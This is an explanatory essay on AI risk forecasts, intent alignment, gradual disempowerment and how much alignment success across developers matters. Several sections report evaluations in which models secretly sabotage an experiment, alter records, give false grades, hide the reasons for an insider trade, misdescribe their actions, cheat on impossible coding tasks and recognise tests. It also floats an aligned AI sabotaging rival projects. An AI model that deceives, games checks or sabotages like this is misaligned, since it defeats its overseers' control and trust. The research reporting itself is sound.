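Even success at every developer might not be enough to prevent disaster. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes a world in which alignment works but disaster follows because too many people have powerful AI.

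Herd begins by arguing that the first aligned AGI will probably take orders from whoever controls it. He thinks the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. He also thinks it is easier to build AI that follows instructions than AI with good values of its own, partly because people can correct the instruction-following kind when they get something wrong.

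The people who control the first AGI could use it to stop anybody else from building one. But if AI improves gradually, the first AGI would have to break into other projects' computers, sabotage them and then watch for new projects. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to make it.

If nobody does, more and more people will control an AGI that can improve itself. Any of them could tell it to hide, build factories that build more factories, and invent weapons that nobody else has. Herd thinks whoever attacks first will probably win. Decent people would hesitate to order an attack, so the first attacker would tend to be one of the worst of these people, and the result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

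This is misuse by people who control an obedient AI, and the risk grows with the number of controllers. Suppose each controller has a 0.5% chance per year of launching an unstoppable attack. With five controllers, the chance of getting through 20 years without one is 61% (0.995^100). With 50 controllers, it is 0.7%. The chance is also 0.7% for five controllers over 200 years, which fits Herd's conclusion that people could survive with a handful of superintelligences under different governments, "but not indefinitely".

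Readers raised several good objections in the comments. One thought that two of Herd's steps contradict each other, because the first attacker's victory would last only if it were feasible to stop everyone else from building AGI. Herd replied that stopping everyone might be feasible but bloody, so better people would put it off until somebody worse did it. He later came closer to the commenter's view, and added to his post that the first groups with AGI would probably try to stop others before it spread, even at some risk.

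Another reader doubted that attackers have such an advantage, since the defenders would have AGI too, usually with far more resources, and both sides could grow exponentially. Herd answered that a ruthless controller would start growing in secret while the others held back, and that it is much easier to release a lot of energy than to build something that can withstand it. But he admitted that nobody knows whether the balance would favor attackers or defenders. Most of the argument depends on this, and a third reader was astonished to find no literature on it.

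Some thought, however, that each new controller could make aggression less attractive, because everyone who wants to survive has a reason to unite against an aggressor. The 0.5% in the arithmetic above would then fall as the number of controllers grew. If it fell in proportion, fifty controllers would be no more dangerous than five. Herd granted that this might be true of nuclear weapons, but with AGI an attacker might hope to win without being destroyed in return. AGI could also spread to far more people, whereas only nine states have nuclear weapons.

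Another reply was that each controller would have a superhuman AI adviser, which would tell them if fighting was likely to end in disaster and cooperation would leave most of them better off. Herd hoped so but wasn't sure that cooperation would be the better choice for everybody. People also sometimes start wars against good advice.

The objections make the disaster Herd describes less certain, but they don't show that technical success alone would prevent it. In the comments, Herd called alignment "already solved" for agents built on language models, in the sense that they are eager to follow instructions, yet he put humanity's odds at roughly 50–50. Some of that pessimism comes from ways alignment could still fail as AI systems learn and change, not only from the spread of AI.

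### A plan that starts with a responsible leader

Written plans often assume which developers they will cover. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Because the two governments control the supply of AI chips, the plan is meant to cover every developer.

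Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That is reassuring if the outcome depends on the share of resources, because the chips they found would outnumber the missing ones by about 66 to 1. But the missing 1.5% might be enough to build a misaligned system, and it's possible that a single such system could do irreversible harm.

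An alignment roadmap that supplements the scenario covers a less favorable world, the third of five that *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks by how much effort goes into safety. The roadmap assumes that no international agreement restricts all developers, that the leading company is responsible, that its managers will make large sacrifices such as slowing down for several months, and that its competitors are between 1 and 12 months behind.

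The company prepares while its AI is still too weak to be a major danger. Once AI greatly speeds up research, the company keeps it under close control and uses it for safety work. It stops making its AI more capable at about the time the AI could take over the research, including aligning its successors. The company then uses most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy. Finally, it hands management of further AI development to that AI, with a little of the lead left.

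At that point the leader may have succeeded, but its competitors are still coming. The roadmap describes four ways in which the trusted AI could prevent them from creating a misaligned superintelligence:

- It could give them the alignment method, if the method is cheap enough that they will use it.
- It could outrun them, so that their systems never catch up.
- It could help bring about regulation that bars them from building such AI or makes them use the method.
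- It could sabotage their projects.

If aligned AI is much slower or more expensive to build, competitors in a hurry will refuse to use the method, and according to the roadmap, their AI would then very probably go rogue. So even if one company succeeds, the plan still depends on the other developers. If the leader had a 60% chance of producing a trustworthy AI, and that AI had a 50% chance of dealing with the competitors in time, the chance that people would be safe would be only 30%.

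Both of those invented figures apply only if the leader is responsible. The roadmap makes the same assumption, which largely rules out the possibility that a company knows how to align superintelligence but skips the work for fear of being overtaken. The roadmap still calls takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of following the plan, because a lead of a few months leaves so little time. It also predicts that real companies will act much less reasonably.

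The leader could instead give up its lead on purpose. It would stop making its AI more capable, put everything into safety research, and offer the results to whoever overtook it, in the hope that the other developer would succeed with its help. The roadmap considers it quite unlikely that a chief executive would agree to this, and plausible that the new leader would make poor use of the research.

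### How much present models differ

Nobody can yet observe whether developers will succeed or fail together at aligning superintelligence. Researchers can run the same tests on models from several companies, but the results apply only to those models.

Anthropic has released its automated audit as a free tool called Petri. In Anthropic's first comparison, in October 2025, 13 models scored from about 0.15 to 0.44 for misaligned behavior, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were near the bottom of that range. OpenAI's older GPT-4o was near the top, along with two of Google's models and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These two OpenAI models were therefore almost as far apart as any two in the comparison. OpenAI's models had also differed from one another a few months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to *Findings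 from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while three other OpenAI models behaved worse than comparable Claude models.

In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026), two AI auditors tested each model in 181 scenarios, and three AI judges from different companies scored the results. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 shared the lead, as in Leike's comparison. xAI's Grok 4 deceived users more often than the other models. It would do things nobody had asked for and then misdescribe them when questioned.

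Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms because they depend on which scenarios it wrote. Comparing companies is also difficult because recent Claude models say much more often than Google's that they are probably in a test, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, but this cut such remarks in Claude models by only about half.

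The later experiments by Lynch and colleagues show how much a ranking can depend on the test. They put models from six companies in fictional workplaces. In one, an AI research agent has orders to run an experiment it objects to, and may secretly disable it. In another, the founder of a failed startup wants company records altered to hide a $35,000 payment to himself.

In a third test, a model has to grade another model that refused an instruction for ethical reasons. The grader learns that an honest grade will help train future models not to refuse. The table shows how often five of the models did the wrong thing, in 20 runs of each workplace scenario and 90 rounds of grading.

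| Model | Secretly disabled the experiment | Altered records | Gave a false grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 55% | 30% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 65% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0% | 100% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 5% | 85% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0% | 5% | 74% |

A different model did worst in each column. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that often sabotaged the experiment in secret, yet it almost never gave a false grade. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever altered the founder's records but usually lied about the grade. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the consequence, so that an honest grade would no longer discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of false grades fell to 3%.

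They caution against using these results to rank companies, because they developed the scenarios by looking for failures in particular models. The refusals in the grading test all came from a Claude model and concerned surveillance or AI welfare, subjects on which other Claude models may be especially inclined to side with it. Models from the same company also differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash altered the founder's records in 13 of 20 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

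Even a perfect score in these scenarios would be weak evidence of safety. A model that misbehaves in none of 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 16%, using a 95% confidence interval. If one misaligned act could be irreversible, developers would need to show a far lower rate than 20 runs can establish, using scenarios that the AI couldn't recognize as tests.

Results are equally mixed on benchmarks that mainly test whether models refuse harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists average scores for eight companies' models, from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.93 for GPT-5, out of a maximum of 1. In the institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), which uses scores retrieved on the same day, the same two models are last and first among six, but they score 0.84 and 0.98. The gap between them is almost four times as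 large on HELM AIR as on HELM Safety.

Companies' safety practices may differ more consistently than their models' test results. Anthropic again received the highest overall grade in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France) all failed. The grades assess how companies manage risk, so a company could fail and still have a well-behaved model. But the grades are relevant to the reckless fifth developer in the example. The three failing companies are also in different parts of the world, so no single government could deal with all of them.

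In the example's terms, the evidence fits developers who share a problem but vary in how carefully they handle it. The best models from the leading companies are close together, and others lag behind. The evidence can't show whether the 70% chance of an easy problem is right, because all these models are still weak enough for people to check what they do.

### How soon others catch up

Alignment at the leading laboratory also has to withstand the actions of people who are not developers in the usual sense. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer publishes the numbers that determine its behavior. One of Herd's readers pointed out that a person could easily remove such a model's good values while leaving its abilities almost intact. Leike similarly thinks that Claude's developer could pretty easily make an evil version that was just as intelligent.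 For open-weight models, success across all developers would have to include everyone who modifies them.

These models aren't far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed by an average of four months in general ability. For hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven. The gap may be wider than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

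All these figures fall within the 1 to 12 months that the roadmap allows between the leader and its competitors, and they are well below the two years that Yudkowsky expected competitors to need. If the same gap held for superintelligence, a laboratory that aligned the first one would have less than a year before anybody could download a comparable system and remove its safeguards.

The gap may widen, though. Companies could stop publishing their most capable models, or governments could forbid it. The leader's AI might also speed up its own research so much that a four-month lead meant a far larger difference in ability than it does now. This larger difference would help if the leader's AI was aligned and make matters worse if it was not.

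## AI that does what its developers intend and a good outcome for humanity

Even if every developer could build AI that did as it was told, the outcome for humanity would depend on what people told it to do. Seth Herd feared that some people would order attacks. Others might give orders that were each harmless but together caused a disaster. The probability that AI does what its developers intend is therefore different from the probability that it turns out well for humanity, although people call both outcomes "alignment".

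### Trying to do what someone wants

The best-known definition of the narrower idea comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this intent alignment and described it as an AI system trying to do what its developers or users want.

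Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a harmful side effect of an action and still be aligned, because the definition concerns motives. In his example, an AI buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI counts as aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. It should also have considered asking, weighing the importance of the choice against the nuisance of a question.

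Intent alignment is separate from competence, so knowing more would make the assistant better at the job without making it more aligned. It is also separate from sharing human values. An AI with human values would care about people regardless of what its operator said, while an intent-aligned AI needs to care only about what its operator wants. Christiano once used "the alignment problem" to mean building AI that shares human values. He has no strong view on which problem should have that name, as long as the narrower one has its own name.

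He calls his definition extremely imprecise. Nobody knows quite what it means for an AI to try to do something, and the AI's training objective doesn't settle what it is trying to do. Evolution selected humans for having offspring, yet few people try to have as many children as they can. He finds the phrase "what H wants", where H is the operator, even more troublesome.

Three invented cases show that an AI can be intent-aligned and still produce a bad outcome. In one, a dictator tells an AI to find everyone likely to join an opposition movement and have them arrested before they meet, and the AI does so flawlessly. An AI with decent values would have refused, and so would have failed Christiano's test for intent alignment.

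In another, a health minister sincerely asks an AI to stop an epidemic as fast as it can. The AI wrongly believes that she would accept closing every emergency ward for a month, and thousands of people die. The AI made an honest mistake, which was deadly because it had so much power. It would have been misaligned if it had known she would object and gone ahead anyway. Christiano's list of errors that an aligned AI might make includes building an unaligned AI by accident, so even an AI takeover could start with an aligned one.

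In the last case, millions of companies, ministries and households each have an AI that does what they ask. Every employer replaces its staff because AI is cheaper. Although nobody asked for this outcome, most people end up with no income and no say in anything.

| Case | Tries to do what its operator wants | Does what its operator wants | Outcome for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator's AI | Yes | Yes | Terrible |
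| The minister's AI | Yes | No | Bad, because of an error |
| Millions of obedient AI systems | Yes, all of them | Yes, one request at a time | Bad, though nobody chose it |

A good outcome is also possible without intent alignment, for instance if the dictator's AI refuses to obey. So neither event guarantees the other, and the probability of one doesn't limit the probability of the other. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that powerful AI will be intent-aligned, a 60% chance of a good future if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The chance of a good future is then 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 55%.

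### The claim that it is already happening

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is optimistic about intent alignment in particular. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he wrote in late 2025 that it "is basically happening", though he was not fully convinced. He compares current models to the world's smartest 12-year-old, very nice and a little naive. He says that as companies apply more reinforcement learning, the models get smarter and better at doing what their developers intend. Developers usually want a model to do what the user intends, but not always. For example, they want it to refuse to help a user build a bomb.

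Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes mostly from experiments in which models misbehaved. In one, by Apollo Research, a model acts as a stock trader. One trader gives the model a secret tip about a merger, and another says everyone is counting on the model. It trades on the tip and then hides the reason. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model inferred that its bosses wanted an illegal trade they could later deny knowing about. The model almost never traded on such tips when the researchers firmly told it not to, and almost always did when they encouraged it.

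Other evidence concerns how easily developers can correct bad behavior. Researchers trained a model to avoid setting off a lie detector that reads its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. Models that learn by trial and error sometimes cheat to get their reward, but Garriga-Alonso had expected much more cheating, and he says models admit it when asked. He thinks models learn what good behavior is from human writing, and that each aligned model can help developers align a slightly smarter one.

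Readers of the version on LessWrong, an online forum, reported worse experiences. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long PDF and got invented ones, then got more invented ones after demanding real ones. This reader thought the model had clearly shaped its answers to please. Another thought there was no need to assume the model had lied, since a made-up quotation naturally resembles the one requested. They disagreed about what the model was "trying" to do, which is the word Christiano's definition uses. A model that tried to read the file and failed was incompetent, while one that tried to look successful was misaligned, but both can produce the same text. Garriga-Alonso tested the file himself, saw a milder version of the problem, and said it had changed his mind a bit.

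Another comment describes behavior that is harder to explain as incompetence. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when it was told not to and asked to report the problem. This counts against the idea that models behave well once they know what people want, as do later workplace tests by Lynch and colleagues, in which some models secretly worked against their instructions. Garriga-Alonso has since added a note calling one of his side remarks naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post".

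He thinks the biggest objection is that current models behave well because they couldn't take over if they tried. He replies that they are also too weak to hide plans to take over. Models write out much of their reasoning before they act, people can read it, and when he wrote, nobody had found a model scheming to take over the world. If models were going to want power later, he would expect to see some sign of it now.

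The strength of this answer depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to reveal itself. Someone might start out thinking that today's methods are equally likely to produce AI that stays safe as it grows more capable and AI that will turn on people when it can. If the dangerous kind had an 80% chance of already revealing itself in its written reasoning, finding no sign of danger there would raise the probability of the safe kind from 50% to 83%. If that chance were only 10%, because the desire for power appears only when power is within reach, the probability would rise to just 53%. Garriga-Alonso seems to believe something like the 80% figure. Evan Hubinger, who is also pleased with current models, expects the danger to come from kinds of training that companies have barely begun, in which case today's clean record is weak evidence of future safety.

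Garriga-Alonso doesn't claim that the future will go well. He ends with a list of problems that would remain even if he is right about intent alignment. Somebody might use AI to become "God-Emperor Forever". Terrorists might make biological weapons. Factory farming might spread, and people might mistreat AI systems that can suffer. Economic incentives might "destroy all value". He also doesn't want to live like a housecat, with nothing useful to do.

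### Losing influence without disobedience

When he worries about economic incentives, he is referring partly to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which works out the case of the many obedient systems in detail. The paper begins with two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is that none of these systems can run without people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

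Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even autocrats a reason to build schools. Ideologies that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities.

AI could remove all this dependence. A company that insists on human decisions would lose to one that lets AI make them faster. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would have little reason to care what its citizens thought. An ideology could outlive its human believers if AI systems kept spreading it. Each change would also make the others harder to resist. For example, companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use the money to lobby against laws that protect workers.

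Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. With *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of a growing economy, until nearly all activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. With *absolute disempowerment*, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems use the same resources more profitably, and they might eventually die out. People would also permanently lose their potential in the milder case, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall.

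They conclude that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". Unlike Christiano, they use "alignment" for how well any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what humans want. A world of powerless people is therefore a failure of alignment in their sense, even though every AI in it might be aligned in Christiano's.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that the convincing versions of this story either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in control, rather than nobody. Humans would stop earning wages, but some of them would still own the companies, land and computers, and obedient AI could invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. The heads of the leading companies and states would have truthful, superhuman advisers to warn them if they were about to lose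 power. These leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement, and each would want one. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Davidson's argument is a good reply to the claim that everyone will lose control. As he acknowledges, it is less comforting for people who aren't among the few dozen in charge. The argument is good news if success means only that some humans remain in control, but it implies that those few dozen will take away ordinary people's say.

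Davidson also tried to write the strongest version of the story. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, and their AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. People prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them what they are losing, and they adopt beliefs that excuse this preference. He found this version more convincing than he expected. But it relies on AI that isn't fully truthful, so it is a less direct test of intent alignment than the original argument.

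In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that society in such scenarios slides toward disaster with hardly any opposition, and that the feedback loops only make matters worse. He argues that real people notice what is happening, organize and fight back, sometimes before the thing they fear has arrived, as when a rumor causes a run on a sound bank. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect the combined pressure from the economy, the state and the culture to wear it down. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that any smooth decline will go as described. But he also thinks the fight over AI could itself be among the most damaging consequences, so his objection isn't a reason to expect a good outcome.

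### Critch's two routes to extinction

Andrew Critch, a longtime AI safety researcher, has estimated a similar danger. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gives humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI and divides the other 85% between two routes to extinction.

| Outcome | Probability | When people's fate is most likely settled | When the last people would die |
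|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out | 35% | Before 2030 (28%) | Before 2040 |
| Humanity survives that stage, gradually gives up control of the Earth to AI, and dies out | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40%) | 2040 to 2050 |
| Humanity survives | 15% | – | – |

The larger figure is for what Critch calls industrial dehumanization. Mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and a few other industries are enough to build and maintain machines. Once AI runs all of them, they no longer need human customers or workers. Farming, health care and education, which serve only people, would shrink. People would then die from pollution, a lack of resources, war or a mixture of these.

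Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Critch expects some people to accept this knowingly. He thinks 1 to 10% of humanity would, out of selfishness, hatred of humanity or a belief that machines deserve to inherit the Earth. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel that way. An AI that obeyed such people would be aligned with its users, so he says technical work on obedience doesn't address this danger.

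Critch's figures also imply that perfectly obedient AI may reduce the risk of extinction by less than the 35 percentage points he assigns to early loss of control, because the futures it saved would still face the later danger. Of the 65% of futures that get through the first stage, those in which humanity dies out gradually make up 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 77%. If the rescued futures were no safer than the rest, preventing early loss of control would raise humanity's chance of survival only from 15% to about 23%, not to the 50% that subtracting 35% from the 85% total risk would suggest.

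Davidson's argument about wealth also applies to Critch. People have a strong instinct not to die, and if they own most of the capital, they can pay to keep farms and hospitals running. If 10% of people were willing to let humanity end, the other 90% would presumably object, and they would include most voters, soldiers and shareholders. Critch answers that the willing minority would gain power along the way because they would automate fastest. That could happen, but only if everyone else tolerated the minority's growing power for years while the air and water got worse. A 77% chance that everyone else would do so seems too high. Critch asks readers to change the forecast if they can, and his own remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people, including health care, where he runs a company.

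### How much of a good future

Humanity could survive without the future going nearly as well as it could. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Buck Shlegeris at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave separate figures for avoiding disaster and for what comes after.

He put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%, and the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong at about 50%. The 50% includes the 35% and events such as a dictatorship or power grab by people who then do terrible things. It excludes cases where the AI or rulers who take over turn out to be fairly reasonable. The 50% is close to the 46% that Christiano gave in 2023 for irreversible damage to humanity's future.

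Greenblatt then considered a future without that sort of catastrophe, in which humans stay in control and broadly sane, alignment works well enough to preserve that control, and most resources in space belong to countries about as democratic as France. He guessed that such a future would achieve 10 to 20% of the value it could have had. On his scale, 0% is a universe run by an AI with some arbitrary aim that he considers worthless, and 100% is what would happen if he thought extremely hard about what to do with everything and deferred to whatever body seemed wisest. A future full of suffering could score below zero. He thinks most of the loss would come from people not reflecting much on how to use such vast resources, and some from disagreements that would remain even if they did.

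On a scale like this, success is a matter of degree, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold before giving a probability of it. The following forecast is invented, except for the 50% in its first row.

| Share of the best achievable value | Probability |
|---|---|
| About 0% | 50% |
| 15% | 35% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% |

The chance of success is 50% if success means avoiding catastrophe, 15% if it means achieving at least 30% of the possible value, and 5% if it means achieving at least 80%. The average across all these futures is about 14% of the possible value, which is a share of value rather than a chance of survival.

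The scale can also change which of two worlds looks better. Greenblatt imagined one world with a 5% risk of AI takeover, where the future achieves 10% of its potential if there is no takeover, and another with an 80% risk, where it achieves 50%. The averages are 0.95 × 10%, or 9.5%, and 0.20 × 50%, or 10%. The second world scores slightly higher, although the first is far better if only takeover risk counts. Greenblatt immediately added that choosing the second would be an awful trade. The deaths in a takeover barely affect these averages, because the scale measures them against the whole reachable universe.

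Many people would reject the scale for that reason. It counts value roughly in proportion to the resources that people use well, so a future that wastes most of the galaxies loses most of the value. Someone who cares mainly that everyone alive is free, healthy and safe might give the same democratic future 90% rather than 15%. Two forecasters could predict the same events and disagree about this figure for purely moral reasons. Greenblatt told Shlegeris that a future with 10% of the value would still contain a great deal of good.

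Shlegeris was more pessimistic. As a young reader of LessWrong, he had assumed that the future would be very good if AI didn't kill everyone. Now he expects countries to get much of what they want, and he doesn't much like what they want. AI takeover is no longer the main source of his uncertainty about how good the future will be. Concentration of power among humans and bad choices by free people seem to him about as important, perhaps more so.

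### Bensinger's survey in 2021

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) is old but still useful because it asked separately about AI failing to do what was intended. In May 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI at his institute, OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely the future was to be worth drastically less than it could have been, but each named a different cause.

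| Cause of the loss | Median, 2021 | Mean, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | 30% | About 40% |

The two causes overlap, so the figures can't simply be added together. Several respondents gave a higher figure for AI not doing what its developers intend, because research might succeed and still not prevent this. For example, a developer could ignore the findings, or a safe method could be too slow to compete. One respondent put the loss from too little research at 20% and the loss from unintended behavior at 90%, reasoning that technical research was only one of many things humanity needed to get right.

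The 70% left after subtracting the 30% median from 100% includes the dictator whose perfectly obedient AI does what he intends, so it isn't the chance of a good future. One respondent pointed out that the future might even benefit if AI ignored its deployers' wishes. This person had answered 56%, assuming that the question meant AI doing things that were bad for the future overall, and said the answer would be more like 38% if the question was taken literally.

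The phrase "drastically less than it could have been" was also ambiguous. One respondent asked whether it covered a future that was wonderful but could have been far better, or only one that was ruined, and gave an answer between the two. On Greenblatt's scale, a democratic future worth 15% of its potential has lost 85%, which sounds drastic, but the survey would count that loss only if one of its two listed causes produced it. Another respondent answered 50% for the loss from unintended behavior, then noticed that this included futures in which nobody ever builds AI advanced enough to achieve the best outcomes. On a narrower reading, their answer was about 15%.

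## What each estimate assumes about effort and events

The respondent who moved from 50% to 15% had at first counted futures in which nobody builds very advanced AI. Forecasters make a similar choice about many other events, such as whether governments agree to slow down, companies spend much on safety, or an accident frightens everyone. An all-things-considered estimate averages over these possibilities, while a conditional estimate assumes one of them.

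Suppose three people share the same beliefs about AI takeover by 2100. They think there is a 60% chance that governments and companies make a serious effort to prevent it, which would leave a 10% risk, and a 40% chance that they don't, which would leave a 50% risk. Each of the three gives a figure for the risk of AI takeover by 2100. One wants to know what will probably happen, so they calculate 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.50 and say 26%. A campaigner who wants people to know what inaction would mean says 50%, and a minister defending a safety program says 10%.

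If the campaign works and the chance of a serious effort rises to 90%, the all-things-considered estimate falls to 14%. The campaigner's 50% stays the same because it applies only if people don't make a serious effort, however likely that is. If they make one, nobody will find out whether the 50% was right.

A view stated without a number can depend just as much on conditions. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI was possible but that we wouldn't get it without regulation. How optimistic he is therefore depends on whether he expects legislators to regulate AI.

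### Five levels of effort

In October 2025, Greenblatt described five situations the world might be in when AI becomes dangerous, and what people worried about misalignment should do in each. The plans range from Plan A, which needs the most political will, to Plan E, which needs almost none.

| Plan | Who makes an effort | What the effort buys |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI improves slowly and under control |
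| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years to spend on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | Safety work during a lead of two to nine months, then a quick and possibly clumsy handover to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company that is barely interested | A little computing power, used to get safety research out of AI and prepare a handover that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Very little, so the priority is to create more political will |

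Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. His remark to Transformer that "risk is very elastic to how much people try" fairly summarizes the gap.

The overall risk is the average of the plans' risks, each weighted by the chance that the world ends up in that plan's situation. In the table below, the risks for Plans A and E are Greenblatt's, and all the other inputs are invented.

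| Plan | Chance of this situation | Takeover risk if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 7% | 0.7% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| C | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| D | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| E | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Overall | 100% | – | 43% |

Plan D contributes almost half of the total risk because it is both likely and dangerous. Plan A is by far the safest but is too unlikely here to affect the total much. If the leading company started to take safety seriously, and the 20% probability of Plan E moved to Plan C, the overall risk would fall from 43% to 34% even if the forecaster's estimate of the risk under each plan stayed the same. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where a company's staff and managers matter most.

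An overall figure is an average, so it must lie between the lowest and highest risks that go into it. Greenblatt's 35% estimate of takeover risk on the Redwood podcast lies between his 7% and 75%, and is compatible with both.

Effort may not explain the whole gap between 7% and 75%, though. Governments might cooperate closely only after AI had done something terrifying, which would probably mean alignment was harder than people had hoped. The risk in worlds that reach Plan A would then be higher than if governments adopted it tomorrow for no particular reason. It could also be lower, if the countries capable of such cooperation are also unusually good at handling everything else. Anyone using these estimates to decide what to do needs to know how much adopting a plan would change the risk, which is harder to estimate than the risk in worlds that have one.

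### What "no effort" means

In 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance of AI takeover, which already accounted for people doing their best to prevent it. A reader replied that without radical change in society, the risk of disaster was at least 95%. Christiano answered that with no policy effort at all, he might put the chance of takeover at 50%. He then corrected himself, saying the 50% applied to a narrower event, takeover by the AI systems that humans build. He thought eventual takeover was quite likely if nobody ever made any effort to prevent it.

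| Assumption | Takeover by AI that humans build | Takeover, including by later AI |
|---|---|---|
| People make a realistic effort | 15% | 22% |
| People make no effort | About 50% | 80–90%, if they never make any and nothing else goes wrong |

The bottom right figure also assumes that no war or other disaster comes first and rules out a takeover. If there were a 20% chance of such a disaster, 85% would become 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%.

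Christiano admitted that "no effort" didn't seem a fully coherent assumption. Government regulation is hard to separate from what companies do voluntarily, and a company that wants to sell an AI model has to make it do roughly what customers ask, which is already some effort at alignment. He imagined a world in which police forces and armies buy AI and use it to enforce the law, but legislators pass few new laws against AI. Someone who imagined companies that don't care whether their products obey could reasonably give a higher number.

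The reader then explained that the 95% was conditional on people's efforts being insufficient for how hard the problem really was, not on people making no effort. That condition nearly guarantees the answer, because insufficient measures by definition don't reliably prevent a disaster, which leaves only luck. The condition includes a world that spent trillions on safety and fell slightly short, but not a world that did nothing and didn't need to.

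Christiano said he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, and that the arguments for it being the strong default hadn't persuaded him. The reader, however, was confident that building powerful AI was easier than aligning it. Christiano suggested that anyone with that confidence might double his takeover figures, which would turn the 22% into 44%. That is still less than half of 95%, but it is an all-things-considered estimate, which the reader declined to give because it depended on how governments and companies would react.

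Greenblatt's 75% risk of takeover under Plan E is higher than Christiano's 50%, even though Plan E allows for slightly more effort, but Christiano's 50% excludes takeovers by later generations of AI. His estimate that includes them is 80–90%, which is higher than Greenblatt's. Karnofsky's condition in *Success without dignity* is milder than either, because the field working on misaligned AI only stops growing. His "more than 10%" chance of avoiding takeover is also a lower bound, so it doesn't conflict with the 25% chance implied by Greenblatt's estimate.

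### Dalrymple's 5–8%

According to Transformer, David Dalrymple's reduced estimate of a 5–8% chance of extinction assumes no further progress on alignment. Taken literally, that would mean alignment staying at its January 2026 level while AI became far more capable.

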